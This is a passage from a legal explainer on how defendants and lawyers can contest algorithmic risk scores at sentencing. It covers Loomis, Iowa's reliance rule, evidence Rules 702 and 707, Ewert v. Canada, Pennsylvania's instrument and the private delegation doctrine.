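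A judge who relies on an improper factor misapplies the law, but the defendant must prove the reliance by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Loomis could not prove that the judge relied on gender, and disclosure of the formula alone would not have changed that. Even if the formula had added two points because he was a man, he would still have had to prove that the judge relied on gender in setting the sentence.

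Iowa similarly requires the defendant to show that the judge relied on the improper factor and was not "merely aware" of it. A sentence is therefore very hard to challenge if the judge read a flawed score and said nothing about it, which is the main reason to ask for findings at the hearing.

An appeal court may also leave a sentence in place because an error was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the result. In Loomis's case, the courts disagreed about whether the trial judge had relied on the COMPAS scores. The State argued at first that he had not. According to Rosenberg, Wisconsin's court of appeals noted that the State had dropped this argument, and the court described the scores as a factor the judge relied on. The Wisconsin Supreme Court read the same record and found that he had given them little or no weight.

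### Why evidence rules give little help

At an American trial, a party offering expert evidence usually has to show that it is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and similar rules in many states, require the opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS would probably fail Wisconsin's version of this test because its method was secret and nobody had completed a local study. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide this question because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin.

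The rules of evidence largely do not apply at federal sentencing. A federal judge may consider information that would be inadmissible at trial, provided it has what the federal sentencing guidelines call "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". A looser rule makes sense because judges need to know about a defendant's family, health and work, and strict rules would exclude many of the letters and reports that help defendants. But a risk score is the kind of technical claim that Rule 702 was written for, and at sentencing it only has to meet the same loose standard as a letter from an employer.

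Even under the looser standard, a lawyer can argue that a secret formula, a population that doesn't resemble the defendant and an unexplained answer are each reasons to doubt a score's probable accuracy. The Rule 702 questions are useful for organising this argument even where they do not bind the judge.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, would not change much here. As Law360 quotes it, the rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output offered without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed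 FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026 on the draft rule, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association opposes the rule, arguing that existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

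Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule would cover only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness presented it, so it would not normally apply to a score in a presentence report. It also would not bind state courts, which use most of these tools, although a state could adopt its own version. A legislature that wants reliability checks at sentencing would have to write them into its sentencing law.

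### A duty of accuracy in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in a Canadian federal prison, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. His case concerned decisions inside prison, such as security classification, not his original sentence.

Ewert relied partly on a statute that requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The government replied that this covered the facts in a prisoner's file but not the results of an assessment tool. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected that distinction. It held that the prison service had breached its duty because the service had known since 2000 of concerns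 that the tools might be culturally biased and had kept using them without checking.

It was enough in Ewert's case that the prison service had a serious reason to doubt the tools and had not done the research. He did not have to prove that they had overstated his own risk. The position in Iowa is nearly the reverse, since a defendant there has to produce evidence that a tool is unsound. The Canadian approach is fairer on this point because an agency with thousands of files can run a validation study that a prisoner cannot.

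Ewert lost his constitutional claims. His equality claim failed because the court did not find enough evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. But the court declared that the prison service had broken the statute. The service then had to look into the concerns and, depending on what it found, change the tools or stop using them. The declaration did not ban the tools in the meantime or cancel any earlier decision about him.

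A lawyer elsewhere should check whether the agency that produces presentence reports has a similar duty of accuracy. If so, writing to ask what the agency has done to test its tool for people like the client may be more productive than a constitutional argument.

### Changing the tool itself

Public criticism can change a tool for everyone, even without proof that the tool affected a particular sentence. The Wisconsin court based its warning about race partly on ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, published weeks before the ruling. Its warning that the tools need continual updating came from an article by the law professor Cecelia Klingele. Neither publication helped Loomis, but every Wisconsin judge who receives a COMPAS score is now supposed to read those warnings.

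Critics of Pennsylvania's instrument achieved more because they could comment before it took effect. The higher cut-off proposed by the student reviewers removed about 120 of every 1,000 people sentenced from the high band, and opposition from the state bar helped keep the label off the judge's form. A defence lawyer could not have obtained either change at a sentencing hearing, because a judge can disregard a score but cannot redesign the instrument.

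The state bar could not stop the instrument altogether because state law required the commission to adopt one, and the compromise version took effect in July 2020. People who object to any use of risk scores therefore have to persuade the legislature, while a commission's hearings are the better place to argue about cut-offs, factors and forms.

A legislature can also make it easier to criticise a tool later. According to MacKenzie and Wallace, Idaho's 2019 statute on pretrial risk tools requires disclosure of an algorithm's logic and data. Because the statute covers pretrial tools, a defendant at sentencing can cite it only as an example. But such disclosure helps more people than a court order in one case, since a researcher can publish any fault they find and every defence lawyer in the state can then use the finding.

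Requiring a "validated" tool, as Iowa and Tennessee do, is less useful if the law does not define the word. *Privatizing Sentencing* cites reporting that some jurisdictions have relied on outdated or unsubstantiated studies to meet such a requirement. A better statute would state how recent the study must be, whom it must cover and who must conduct it.

*Privatizing Sentencing* also makes the broader constitutional argument that a state in effect hands part of its sentencing power to a private business when it buys a risk tool from a company and its judges rely on scores they cannot examine. Whoever builds the tool has to decide what counts as reoffending, which traits to include and where "high risk" begins. These are public policy decisions, but a company making them is not bound by constitutional limits in the same way as the government.

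This argument rests on the private delegation doctrine, which courts developed in the 1930s to stop legislatures from giving government power to private parties without adequate control. The Note focuses on the people who design algorithms, while other scholars worry about delegating decisions to the algorithms themselves. Focusing on the designers makes it easier to say who should be held responsible for a bad cut-off.

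A state's lawyers would reply that the company only gives advice, because the judge still sets the sentence. That reply is strong where the judge is free to ignore the score, but weaker in a state such as Kansas, where the LSI-R score determined whether Stone could be placed under community corrections. The doctrine has been largely dormant since the New Deal, so a defendant would be unwise to rely on it alone. The Note recommends that legislatures, rather than courts, act by passing stronger statutes that give judges enough information to understand and apply the scores.
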